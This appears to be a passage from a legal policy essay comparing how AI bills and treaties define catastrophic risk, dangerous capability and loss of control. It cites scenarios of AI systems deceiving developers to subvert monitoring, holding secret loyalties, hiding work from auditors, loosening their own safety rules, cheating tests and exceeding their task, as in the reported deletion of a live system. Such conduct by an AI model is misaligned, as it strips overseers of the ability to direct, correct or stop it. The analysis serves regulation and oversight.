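| AI Kill Switch Act | Above both figures | Above both, if the attacks are one course of conduct |
| EU "systemic risk" | Unclear, because the harm is grave but local | Probably covered, because the harm spreads at scale |

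The explosion misses California's threshold because the harm must exceed either the casualty figure or the property figure on its own. A law could instead express each harm as a share of its own threshold and add the shares, so that any total above 1 qualifies. Forty deaths are 0.8 of the casualty figure and $700 million is 0.7 of the property figure, for a total of 1.5. This formula treats mixed harms more fairly, but it is more precise than forecasts of AI harm are. Counting serious injuries along with deaths achieves much of the same result, since an explosion that kills 40 people will usually seriously injure at least 11 others, which brings the casualties above 50.

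SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what could foreseeably happen, so the death toll also doesn't determine whether there was such a risk. The same explosion might have killed 400 people during a busier shift. A developer that learned of the 40 deaths could not safely conclude that its model was below the threshold.

SB 53 uses yet another rule for reporting, and its results are uneven. If a model escapes control and kills one person, the developer has to report it. If a user kills 40 people with a chemical weapon made with help from a model that was following instructions, the only category that fits is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Lawyers could argue about whether 40 deaths are enough to meet that definition.

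Whether the hospital attacks count under SB 53 depends on the meaning of "single incident", which the law does not define. Courts have struggled with similar wording. After the attacks of September 2001, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and its insurers litigated for years over whether the two plane strikes were one "occurrence" or two, and juries reached different answers for different policies. A developer would argue that 300 attacks on 300 hospitals are 300 incidents, and a regulator would reply that they were a single campaign carried out by one agent with one fault.

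Some limit of this kind makes sense because hundreds of millions of people use the most popular models, and over several years any product on that scale will probably contribute to more than 50 deaths. Without the words "single incident", the law might treat every popular model as a catastrophic risk. But the phrase also excludes the harm done when one fault repeats in thousands of places, to which software is especially prone. The law could instead count together incidents that share a cause and happen within, say, twelve months. This would cover the hospital attacks and leave out unrelated misuse by separate users.

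### Causal contribution and public information

The Kill Switch Act applies to conduct that "causes" the harm, whereas SB 53 requires only that the model "materially contribute" to it. The difference matters most when a person is also to blame. For example, a chemist might kill 60 people with the help of a textbook, a careless supplier and a model that worked out why a synthesis kept failing. The chemist is the obvious cause, and the developer's lawyers would describe the model as just one of several tools. "Materially contribute" fits such cases better because several people and things can contribute to one event, but a court must still decide how much help is material. The model's contribution is doubtful if the chemist would have solved the problem alone within a week, but fairly clear if the chemist had been stuck for a year.

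SB 53's public-information exclusion leaves out risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Supporters can argue that a developer shouldn't be responsible for information that any library would have supplied. The objection is that much of the danger lies in collecting and explaining scattered public facts. The wording partly meets this objection because it exempts information, not assistance in general. The exclusion would cover a model that repeats a published procedure, but probably not one that diagnoses the chemist's particular failure, since no publication covers that exact problem.

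The words "other than a foundation model" prevent a developer from defending a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same answers. Without them, one careless release would give every developer of a similar model that defense.

The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act partly loses this protection. It extends the weapons route to cyber weapons and replaces the requirement that help be "expert-level" with a requirement that it be "assistance that is not publicly available". The separate exclusion for public information still refers to sources other than a foundation model, but the new phrase does not. If anyone could download a rival model that gave the same help, a developer could argue that the help was publicly available. Read literally, a model that is open to the public makes its own assistance publicly available. A court would probably reject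 such an absurd reading, but repeating the reference to foundation models there would remove the problem.

### Foreseeable and material

SB 53 also has a probability test, although it sets no percentage. The risk must be foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable developer could have anticipated it, and material, meaning that it is large enough to matter. Suppose evaluators estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing a model will lead to 100,000 deaths. The expected toll is 100 deaths, twice the threshold of 50, but a lawyer might well dismiss a 0.1% chance as remote. It is unclear from the definition whether to judge the risk by expected deaths or by probability alone.

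In practice, developers decide for themselves how much risk is material. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that large developers must publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers know their systems best, and a fixed percentage in a statute would imply that somebody can measure such probabilities. But letting a company write the test it has to pass is uncomfortable. It would be a modest improvement to state that materiality depends on severity as well as probability, so that a small chance of an enormous harm can count as material.

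Foreseeability protects less well against new types of harm. If nobody could reasonably have anticipated a harm, the definition doesn't cover it until it has happened once, because only then can every developer foresee it.

### Defining the hazard by outcome or by precursor

All of these definitions describe a harmful result and connect the system to it. A definition could instead leave out the result and name the precursor capabilities that make it possible. Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who has worked for technology companies, argues for this approach in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (Hernandez, 2025). She criticizes the idea of banning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, by defining it as whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a rule could not apply until the harm had occurred,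 when nobody would be left to enforce it.

Hernandez would instead prohibit measurable capabilities, for example autonomous replication, large-scale acquisition of resources and systematic deception. She would combine this with strict liability, under which a company is liable for a violation even if it was neither intentional nor careless. She wants precise lines because of her view of corporate tax, where multinationals plan their affairs right up to the legal limit and, by her estimate, get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. She argues that society can survive an occasional wrong verdict in a murder trial, but not a ban on AGI that companies mostly avoid.

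Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses figures such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kg over 300 km. The comparison is useful, but she overstates it. International inspectors assume that somebody could make a bomb from the first two amounts, though countries may lawfully hold far more under inspection. The missile figures come from a voluntary export arrangement. So governments mostly use these numbers to decide what to inspect or license, and seldom to ban anything. This still supports using precursors, but it suggests that a measurable threshold is most useful for deciding when to look closely at a system.

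A bigger problem with her argument about timing is that it overlooks the word "could". A law against systems that *could cause* extinction relies on a forecast, so a regulator can act before anything happens, whereas a law against systems that *have caused* it would be useless. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk and the EU's definition of systemic risk both rely on forecasts in this way. Hernandez herself calls the EU definition workable in the discussion below her post, although it too refers to foreseeable effects and lists no precursors.

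The objection about timing applies to the casualty provision of the Kill Switch Act, which takes effect only after at least 10 people have died or $100 million has been lost. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a broader power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's other incident categories can apply earlier, but only to failures of control.

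Hernandez still has a strong point about proof. A regulator who wants to act on a forecast has to persuade somebody that it is right, and a company can always find an expert who disagrees. An evaluator can try to test whether a model can copy itself to another server, but not whether it could end humanity.

### Replies to the precursor approach

One reader of Hernandez's post objected by citing the former US ban on assault weapons, which listed particular models and features. The reader thought the limit of ten rounds per magazine made sense, because people can sometimes stop a gunman who has to reload. But many of the other features were about appearance, and more powerful hunting rifles remained legal, so in the reader's view the list had drifted from its purpose of reducing deaths. Hernandez had argued earlier that, whatever the ban's flaws, its precise definitions made it legible in law.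 Both are right, and together their points suggest a test for any precursor: would a system without this feature be less dangerous? A system's ability to copy itself to outside servers passes this test fairly well. A particular score on a deception test does less well, since a developer could train a model to pass the deception test and change little else.

Another reader, who works in Tokyo, questioned the need for bright lines at all. They said Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some lines vague, publishes non-binding answers to companies' questions, and penalises firms that follow the text of the law while defeating its purpose. An AI regulator could do the same. Hernandez worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. Vague criminal laws also raise a constitutional problem in the United States, although an agency that issues licences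 has more freedom to use vague rules.

The most serious objection is that nobody knows where the thresholds should be. Physicists can work out the critical mass of plutonium from measurements that carry little danger, but researchers have no such method for finding the level of ability at which an AI system could escape containment or take over its own development. An experiment to find that level might create such a system. This objection does not rule out the precursor approach, but any threshold needs a wide margin. One reader therefore proposed starting with an overly broad definition and narrowing it as knowledge improves.

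Another suggestion was to treat every system as AGI unless it is verifiably incapable, for instance because its developer trained it only on protein structures. Somebody objected that a similar rule for nuclear weapons would cover a glass of tap water. The objection is fair if the rule bans the systems it covers, but much less fair if it requires their developers to apply for approval.

A drafter can define dangerousness by both outcomes and precursors. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, and it separately lists particular chemicals for declaration and inspection. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the agent was not yet on the lists, but the general ban still covered it. An AI law could similarly combine a general description of the harm, to cover unforeseen cases, with a list of precursors for everyday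 enforcement. The general description would work best in rules on licensing or emergency orders, where an official can act without proving a crime.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence development, combines the two approaches in a draft treaty. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with cognitive performance so far above the human level that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could verify this about a real system, so the draft requires the parties to presume that a developer aims to create superintelligence if it works without authorisation from the treaty's agency and exceeds the treaty's limits on AI development.

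An inspector then needs to establish only that a limit was breached without authorisation. The definition of superintelligence explains the treaty's purpose, while enforcement relies on the limits. These are deliberately low to leave a wide margin, because the critical mass is unknown. The draft counts any cluster of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors as a "covered chip cluster", even though its drafters think clusters of that size are probably still safe for some time.

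The presumption can be unfair. A hospital group that trained an oversized diagnostic model without permission would have broken the rules, but would not have been trying to build a superintelligence. The presumption could also fail in an American criminal court, because prosecutors there must prove intent when it is part of the crime, and a legislature cannot simply declare it proved. A country implementing the treaty would do better to make the unauthorised breach itself an offence, so that prosecutors would not need to mention superintelligence.

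Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in the bill they announced on September 3, 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, contains two tests joined by "or". A system is a superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if a developer could easily modify it to reach that level. It is also a superintelligence if it is capable enough to strip humanity of its power, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

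Because of the "or", a system that meets only the human-level test is still banned. A tutoring program that matched an ordinary person in many subjects would fall under the ban even if it had no means of disempowering anyone. "Match" is also a low bar for something called superintelligence, and a prosecutor could plausibly argue that the leading models of 2026 already meet it. The MIRI definition avoids this result because it requires a system to be superhuman enough to destroy humanity. The tutor would fall outside that definition, although its developer could still break the treaty's limits.

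Replacing "or" with "and" would create a different gap. A specialised system that designed and released pathogens might be able to destroy humanity, but it would escape the ban because it lacked broad abilities in areas such as law, music or accounting. The change would also help developers of general systems, because prosecutors would have to prove in every case that the system could disempower humanity. The sponsors' choice of "or" is therefore defensible, but it makes the wording of the human-level test very important.

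The sponsors had tightened that test by the time they introduced the bill on September 23. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines a superintelligence as a system that "exceeds" human performance and capabilities across "most domains", or could destroy or disempower humanity. The definition no longer refers to "undermining" the government, which might have covered a good disinformation tool. These changes are improvements, but the published definition still leaves unclear which humans are the standard, and an offence that can carry 20 years in prison should be clearer. The ban might apply to existing systems if the standard is the average adult, but it would start much later if the standard is the best specialist in each field.

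The disempowerment test covers more outcomes than MIRI's definition, which mentions only the destruction of humanity. An AI system that permanently took over the world's governments while leaving people alive would satisfy the Sanders–Casar definition but arguably not MIRI's. But proving that a system meets the test is just as hard. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill is still in committee and that its prison terms would apply to certain people who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so prosecutors would probably have to rely on a company's internal test results and warnings from its staff.

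The bill's provisions on precursors may be easier to enforce than its definition of superintelligence. According to the press release, the bill would immediately halt some other dangerous capabilities, including developing biochemical weapons and developing new AI in place of humans. Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Evaluators can at least observe how much of a company's research its models do. But if the statute said "without human input", a company could keep one employee to approve each step and claim that the ban did not apply. A safer wording would refer to the share of the research that the models do, whether or not a person approves it.

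## Covering systems that are hazardous while under control

A system can be hazardous while it does exactly what its controller wants. Control lets a person use a system for their own ends, so it protects others only if those ends are harmless. For example, a model that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a poisoner than one that sometimes refuses or loses track of the task.

Several people can also control the same system at once. A customer using a commercial model directs it, while the developer can correct it or cut off the customer's access. An employee with privileged access may be able to do all of this without telling anyone. A law that refers only to "control" does not specify whose control counts, and the legal gaps differ depending on whether the controller is a user with a harmful aim, a developer or insider, or a state.

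### A user with a harmful aim

SB 53 handles this case well when the harm comes from a weapon of mass destruction, because its provision on weapons assistance applies even if a person supervised the model at every step.

Cyberattacks are different, because in the text that CounselStack reproduces they count only if they happen without meaningful human oversight. If a hacker uses a model to shut down a region's hospitals and approves each command before it runs, the attack does not count, even though the hacker's supervision probably makes it more effective. The same condition applies to the other listed crimes, so the law covers an agent that extorts companies by itself but not one that does so under a criminal's close direction.

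This gap appeared late in the drafting. The version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as a dangerous capability, with no condition about oversight. By September the legislature had applied the same oversight condition to cyberattacks as to the other crimes.

The gap in SB 53 is narrower in practice than it looks, because the law mainly misses models that need a skilled human partner. Catastrophic risk depends on what could foreseeably happen, so a model that can run a large attack alone presents the risk even if a particular hacker chooses to watch it. A regulator could also argue that oversight is "meaningful" only when the overseer is trying to prevent harm, though the law does not specify whose oversight it means.

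The FRONTIER Act would close part of the gap by adding cyber weapons to the assistance route. The U.S. House text does not define a cyber weapon, so a court would have to decide whether the term covers, for example, a tool that scans for unlocked servers. Like California's law, the bill would not cover extortion or murder carried out by a system under a criminal's direction.

The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to interpret. Its casualty provision covers conduct "unintended by a developer or operator". If a model helped a poisoner, the company's lawyers would argue that the model did what its user asked and that the poisoner caused the deaths. But the developer presumably did not intend that use, and the "or" may mean that the developer's lack of intent is enough. The Act does not define "operator", although a passage on notices in the U.S. House of Representatives text refers to "each operator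 or user", which suggests that they are different people. A drafter who wants to cover misuse should do so explicitly.

The same bill would require companies to be able to suspend any account or user that they or the Secretary of Homeland Security identify as likely to break the law. This would be useful against misuse, though the Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk is simpler because it does not depend on who directs the model.

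### A developer or insider

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse or warn somebody. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of a report on how small groups could seize power, describes three ways that advanced AI could remove that need. Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them, AI systems could have secret loyalties that tests do not reveal, or a few people could have exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires. Forethought thinks leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup.

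*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI systems that companies use internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next model before anyone outside has seen it. Without oversight, members of the group gradually begin to use it to consolidate power. *AI Integrity* (2026), a study of backdoors and secret loyalties, explains that ordinary security may fail here because senior leaders can often override security controls and can justify unusual access more easily than a junior engineer. Both works describe what could happen but give little basis for estimating how likely it is.

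SB 53 would probably not cover the executive in this scenario. A bloodless coup might fall below the law's harm thresholds, and even if people died, the executive's direction would count as human oversight and the model would not be evading anyone's control.

A secret loyalty is closer to the law's wording, because the model would hide something from the company that built it. SB 53 requires a report when a model uses deceptive techniques against its "frontier developer" to subvert monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. But the developer may not count as deceived if its chief executive arranged the deception. Courts usually treat a senior officer's knowledge as the company's, with an exception for an officer who acts against the company's interests. The law could avoid this argument by referring to deception of the people responsible for oversight, including the board.

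Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover internal use, and large developers must send the government summaries of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. The executive who is misusing a model may also approve the summary, so employees are a better source of warnings. However, SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. An engineer in another department who noticed the executive's private access would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Extending the special protection to every employee would be an easy improvement.

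Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order could restrict a model's internal use by particular people or for particular purposes, which is a more suitable remedy than a complete shutdown. Commerce could bar the executive from using the model while the rest of the company kept using it. But Commerce would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill's definition of that risk has the same gaps as California's.

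The Kill Switch Act covers only technology that a company offers to third parties, so it would not apply to a model the company kept to itself. This is a serious omission because the newest and most capable models are usually internal. If the company sold access, some of the bill's provisions could apply even to an obedient model. Concealment from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident whether or not somebody ordered it, so a company that told its agents to hide their work from an auditor's monitoring software could trigger the bill.

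### A state

SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the FRONTIER Act repeats the exclusion almost word for word. The exclusion was not in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 and was one of the later concessions to the bill's opponents.

The exclusion makes more sense in a California law than in a federal one. Under the US Constitution, a state has very little power to regulate federal agencies, so California gave up little by leaving them out. Congress can regulate those agencies, so the FRONTIER Act could have covered them. Supporters of the exclusion can argue that armed forces need weapons that are dangerous by design, that the laws of war already govern their use, and that a civilian agency should not be able to suspend a military system during a conflict.

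The exclusion covers only "lawful" uses, so it would not protect a president's use of an AI system to cancel an election. But the government's own lawyers would be the first to judge whether a use was lawful, perhaps in a classified memo, and a court might not rule for months. Meanwhile, a company that had built the system could treat the risk as excluded. The lawfulness requirement is therefore weakest against heads of state and military officials, two of the groups that Forethought worries about most.

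It is also unclear how far the exclusion extends to contractors. If a company trains a model for the Pentagon, some of the risk comes from the company's own development work, which is arguably not government activity. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments. A foreign intelligence service that got a model's help with a nerve agent would be like any other user with a harmful aim.

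The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so even unlawful military use falls outside it. By contrast, the bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal includes weaponization by foreign adversaries and serious erosion of civil liberties in its list of harms, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The list does not include weaponization by the American government, although erosion of civil liberties could cover domestic mass surveillance.

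MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would bind states directly. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22, for governments as well as companies. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned that AI systems will escape human control, but they note that the same limits would reduce misuse and concentrations of power. They also concede that the agreement would create some authoritarian risks, because it requires monitoring chips worldwide.

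A federal drafter could keep military systems outside the Commerce Department's authority without leaving them unsupervised. In 1988 Congress created an independent board to review safety at the nuclear weapons plants, which the civilian nuclear regulator does not oversee. The board makes recommendations to the Energy Secretary but cannot issue orders. A similar board for military AI, with security-cleared staff and a duty to report to Congress, would be a reasonable compromise. The law could then exempt military systems only from the civilian agency's orders, without changing the definition of the hazard.

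### The case for a separate dangerousness trigger

The three controllers show why a law needs a trigger that does not depend on a failure of control. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader imagined AI systems that take over a country on somebody's instructions and hand the power back to that person. The reader remarked that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, would then seem to be working. A test for loss of control would not detect a problem with these systems, even though they had overthrown a government.

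A hazardous system can also pass from its developer's control into someone else's. Suppose a criminal group steals the weights of a model that its developer had managed perfectly. The model has not changed or escaped, but the group can now run it on its own computers and train the safeguards away. SB 53 treats such a theft as a reportable incident only once it results in death or bodily injury. By then the state has missed its chance to warn people. The July 2025 draft did not require death or injury, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act covers a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but it has no category for theft by people.

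Publishing the weights has a similar effect, but the developer does it deliberately. Anyone who downloads a copy controls it, and the developer can no longer stop that copy from being used. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could ignore the order, so the only good time to judge the model's danger is before publication.

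Some controlled uses also make a later loss of control more likely. The same LessWrong reader argued that anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI to seize power and cannot easily use other people to check it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. If so, a law that applies only once there is evidence of lost control would often apply too late.

### Objections to a dangerousness trigger

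Some critics would blame the use of a system rather than the system itself. Stanford Law School's *Defining "Unreasonably Dangerous" AI* partly supports this view. It would judge an AI application by its intended use, its complexity, the sophistication of its user and whether it can explain its results. Under this approach, a diagnostic system might be acceptable when a licensed doctor uses it but unreasonably dangerous when an amateur does.

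How someone uses a system is the right basis for punishing them, since a chemist who asks about toxins to treat poisoning has done nothing wrong. It is a weaker basis for deciding which precautions a developer must take. A company with a hundred million users cannot know what each of them intends, and after it publishes the weights it cannot see how people use them. Governments license explosives because of what they can do, whether or not a buyer is known to plan harm. The Stanford approach itself considers two properties of the system, complexity and explainability, before any harm has occurred.

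A second worry is that a dangerousness trigger would cover general-purpose ability. Knowledge of chemistry helps people make medicines as well as poisons, and a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner fix them. For biological and chemical weapons, the law can address this worry by covering only specialised help that ordinary chemists and biologists seldom need, and by requiring secure weights and checks on users rather than banning the model.

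The reply is weaker for hacking, because defenders and attackers need much the same ability. A trigger based on that ability would cover most leading models, and a regulator couldn't use it to decide which ones to restrict. A better rule would attach light duties to the ability and vary access by user, for example by giving the strongest cyber features only to security teams with verified identities.

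Existing criminal law is another reason to doubt that a new trigger is necessary, though this argument is persuasive for ordinary fraud or theft and fails for the largest harms. Murder, hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes, whether or not the offender uses an AI system. After an ordinary fraud or theft, a court can punish the offender and order compensation. But the threat of prison will not deter an attacker who expects to die, and someone who seizes a government may control the prosecutors. Criminal law also does not normally require developers to find out what their models can do. A separate trigger is easiest to justify for harms that a later trial cannot put right, so it should not cover ordinary fraud.

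### Contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms

European biotechnology law already combines a judgment about danger with a matching level of control. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009) governs laboratories and factories that work with genetically modified micro-organisms behind physical barriers. The laboratory's assessment goes as follows:

1. It identifies the harmful properties of the original micro-organism, of the inserted genetic material and its source, and of the vector that carries the material in.
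2. From these it works out the level of risk that the modified organism presents.
3. It considers the surroundings, the scale of the work and any unusual operations, such as infecting animals or using equipment that creates a fine spray. These can raise or lower the level.
4. It assigns the activity to one of four classes, each with its own level of containment.

| Class | Risk | What the laboratory must do before starting | Examples of the laboratory measures |
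|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | Notify the authority when it first uses the premises, and keep a record of its assessment | Suitable protective clothing |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority, and wait up to 45 days if the premises are new to this class | Restricted access, a biohazard sign |
| 3 | Moderate | Obtain written consent, which can take 45 to 90 days | An isolated laboratory, usually with filtered extract air |
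| 4 | High | Obtain written consent, which can take 45 to 90 days | An airlock, filtered air in both directions, a shower |

The class applies to the whole activity, not just the organism, but classification starts with the organism's harmful properties. A laboratory holding a lethal virus needs good locks because of the danger, and having them does not move the virus into class 1. An AI law could similarly assess how dangerous a model is before taking its developer's controls into account.

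The directive also sensibly requires the stricter measures when the class is in doubt, until the authority agrees that the evidence justifies lighter ones. The laboratory must review its assessment as soon as there is reason to think that new knowledge has made it out of date. The authority can also suspend the work.

The comparison fails for AI in three ways. First, a laboratory can usually start from published lists that rank natural micro-organisms by the disease they cause, but AI models have no comparable lists. Second, a micro-organism will seldom gain a major new ability during a week's work, while a model can gain one in minutes when a customer connects it to laboratory software or finds a better prompt. Third, the directive requires a laboratory to inform the authority of any change that could significantly affect the risk. If every customer of a popular model had to do this, the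 authority would receive thousands of notices a day.

The barriers are meant to limit contact between the organism and the public, whereas a commercial developer wants the public to use its model. A separate EU directive covers the deliberate release of modified organisms, and publishing a model's weights resembles release much more than contained use.

The directive also assumes that the people in charge want the barriers to work. An airlock does little to stop a scientist from carrying a sample out in a pocket, and a stop button is likewise useless if the executive does not want to press it.

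A drafter can still borrow the method by classifying a deployment, meaning the model together with its permitted tools and users. The developer would assess the most dangerous permitted combination, and customers could then make changes within those limits without telling anyone. Adding a tool outside the limits would require a new assessment. The directive also exempts a type of organism only with documented evidence of safety, including evidence of genetic stability where instability could make it unsafe. An AI law could likewise exempt a model only if it stays weak after fine-tuning and with better tools.

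### Chemicals and their intrinsic properties

European chemicals law separates danger from circumstances more sharply. Under Regulation 1272/2008, known as CLP, officials classify a substance by the kinds of harm it can cause. *ECJ upholds overturning of titanium dioxide's classification*, from Germany's risk assessment institute (BfR), states that this classification does not assess the actual risk to health. A carcinogen keeps its classification even if it stays in a sealed drum. Other rules limit workers' and consumers' exposure to it.

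For AI, this would mean classifying a model by what it can do, regardless of who controls it, and leaving safeguards to other provisions. A developer couldn't avoid the classification by promising to be careful, and the government would already have classified the model as dangerous before anyone bought or stole it.

A long dispute over titanium dioxide, a white pigment common in paints, medicines and toys, shows the weak point. In 2019 the European Commission classified it as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled, in powders containing at least 1% particles no wider than 10 micrometres. Manufacturers and other businesses sued, and the General Court annulled the classification.

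The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (2022) gives two reasons for annulling the classification of titanium dioxide. First, the scientific committee behind the classification had misjudged a key study because it overlooked how the particles clump together and take up more room in the lungs. Second, the court held that only an intrinsic property, one that a substance has "in and of itself", could justify the classification. Titanium dioxide was hazardous only as particles of a certain form and size, in quantities that overloaded the lungs.

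On appeal, an Advocate General, who advises the higher court, argued that intrinsic properties should include physical characteristics as well as chemical composition, according to the law firm CMS's *Titanium Dioxide (E171)*. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025) reports that the judges upheld the annulment because the assessment of the study was flawed, and found it unnecessary to examine the other ground, which concerned intrinsic properties. The Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2025), notes that "intrinsic property" still has no definition.

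An AI developer could use the General Court's reasoning almost unchanged, arguing that its model cannot design a pathogen by itself and could do so only after a user added a biology database, a long prompt and a week of computing time. This argument would be a much bigger problem for AI than for chemicals, since nearly all of a model's most dangerous abilities depend on such additions. A developer may also change its model every few weeks, whereas a chemical stays the same from one drum to the next.

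A drafter should avoid words such as "intrinsic" and "inherent", and should state in the definition which prompts, tools and modifications count. A model could count as dangerous if it can give the specified help "with any prompt, tool or modification that a likely user could reasonably obtain, whether or not a person directs it". The last clause would cover a model that hacks under human supervision, which SB 53 misses. People would still argue about the word "reasonably", but they would be arguing about which tools people can get, which an evaluator can find out.

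## Writing the loss-of-control condition

A loss-of-control condition has to specify who must lose control, what they must no longer be able to do, and for how long. Drafters have four main definitions to copy from, and these would apply to quite different events:

- The EU's voluntary code, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
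- Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems running "outside of anyone's control", where getting control back would be "extremely costly or impossible".
- The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, pending in the Senate, lists seven kinds of conduct, any one of which is enough. In the U.S. Senate text they include deviating from rules, operating beyond the intended scope, pursuing unintended goals and subverting oversight.
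- The AI Kill Switch Act, pending in the House, covers a system that pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator". The U.S. House of Representatives text adds four examples, such as altering safety restrictions without authorisation.

### Whose control, and over what

The hardest test to meet is that a system be outside "anyone's control". A stolen model does not meet it, because the thieves control their copy, but a definition that named the developer would cover the theft. Other industries use "loss of control" in both senses. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, found that in the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source, and that in defence it can mean an enemy gaining control of a weapon.

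"Anyone" also leaves a loophole, because a rogue agent that still took orders from one accomplice would be under someone's control. A safer definition would specify whose control counts, such as that of people with authority to direct or stop the system.

A definition that refers to both the developer and the operator causes problems when the two disagree. Suppose a company tells a model to write malware, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to. Read literally, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill treats the refusal as a loss of control, since the system has behaved contrary to an operator's instruction. The Kill Switch Act probably does not, because the developer intended the refusal. But its phrase "the developer or operator" could also mean that a goal is unintended whenever either of them did not intend it. A drafter can prevent this by counting an operator's instructions only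 as far as the developer allows them.

People can lose the power to set a system's goals, to direct its actions, or to shut it down. Shutdown is the easiest to check, because the system either stops when told to or keeps running. Direction is much harder to check, especially if the law requires that people can "reliably" direct the system. Stix and colleagues point out that a system that cheats on a test arguably meets the EU definition already, because its user could not reliably direct it to do the task. Goals are harder still, because nobody can observe them directly.

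### Ability, duration and drift

The EU wording depends on what people are able to do, while the two American bills depend on what the system does. If a network fault disables the only stop command for a well-behaved system, the EU wording applies because the operators can no longer stop it. Neither bill's definition covers this case, because the system has not misbehaved.

The ability to control a system is harder to classify when nobody uses it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators check an agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. It also recounts how an Amazon Web Services coding agent, assigned a routine bug in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the live system and caused a 13-hour outage, although someone watching the agent could presumably have stopped it.

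A reasonable test for loss of control is whether people could stop the system in time to matter. A person who learns of a deletion afterwards could not have done so. Requiring only that a stop command exist would leave such a case out, while requiring constant supervision would make every unattended overnight job a loss of control.

Bengio and colleagues' definition differs from the others mainly on duration. Their 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still does. Their newer phrase, "extremely costly or impossible", gives different results in at least two situations. If the only way to stop an agent is to switch off a country's largest cloud provider, there is a clear path to regaining control but it is extremely costly, so only the newer wording clearly applies. If engineers don't know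 how to stop an agent on Monday but find a cheap fix on Tuesday, the older wording arguably applied on Monday, while the newer wording never applied.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases, and bases its response plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". That distinction works for planning but works badly for an official in the first hour of an incident, who cannot know how costly recovery will be. For a report or an emergency order, the law should refer to something people can establish at the time, such as a failed attempt to stop the system.

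People can also lose control without any incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) predicts that this will happen the way a Hemingway character went bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." The Singapore document covers both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge passive loss of control but limit their section on loss of control to the active kind.

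A reporting deadline needs a starting date, and gradual drift doesn't have one. The law can deal with drift better through a recurring duty, such as requiring a hospital to show every year that its staff can still run a ward without the scheduling system.

### The four definitions compared

The table applies each definition to five invented cases.

| Case | EU code | Bengio and colleagues | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | AI Kill Switch Act |
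|---|---|---|---|---|
| A network fault disables the stop command of a well-behaved system | Yes | No, if the repair is easy | No | No |
| An agent loosens its own safety rules, and its operator reverses the change within a minute | Arguably | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model refuses an operator's order to write malware | Probably not | No | Yes, read literally | Probably not |
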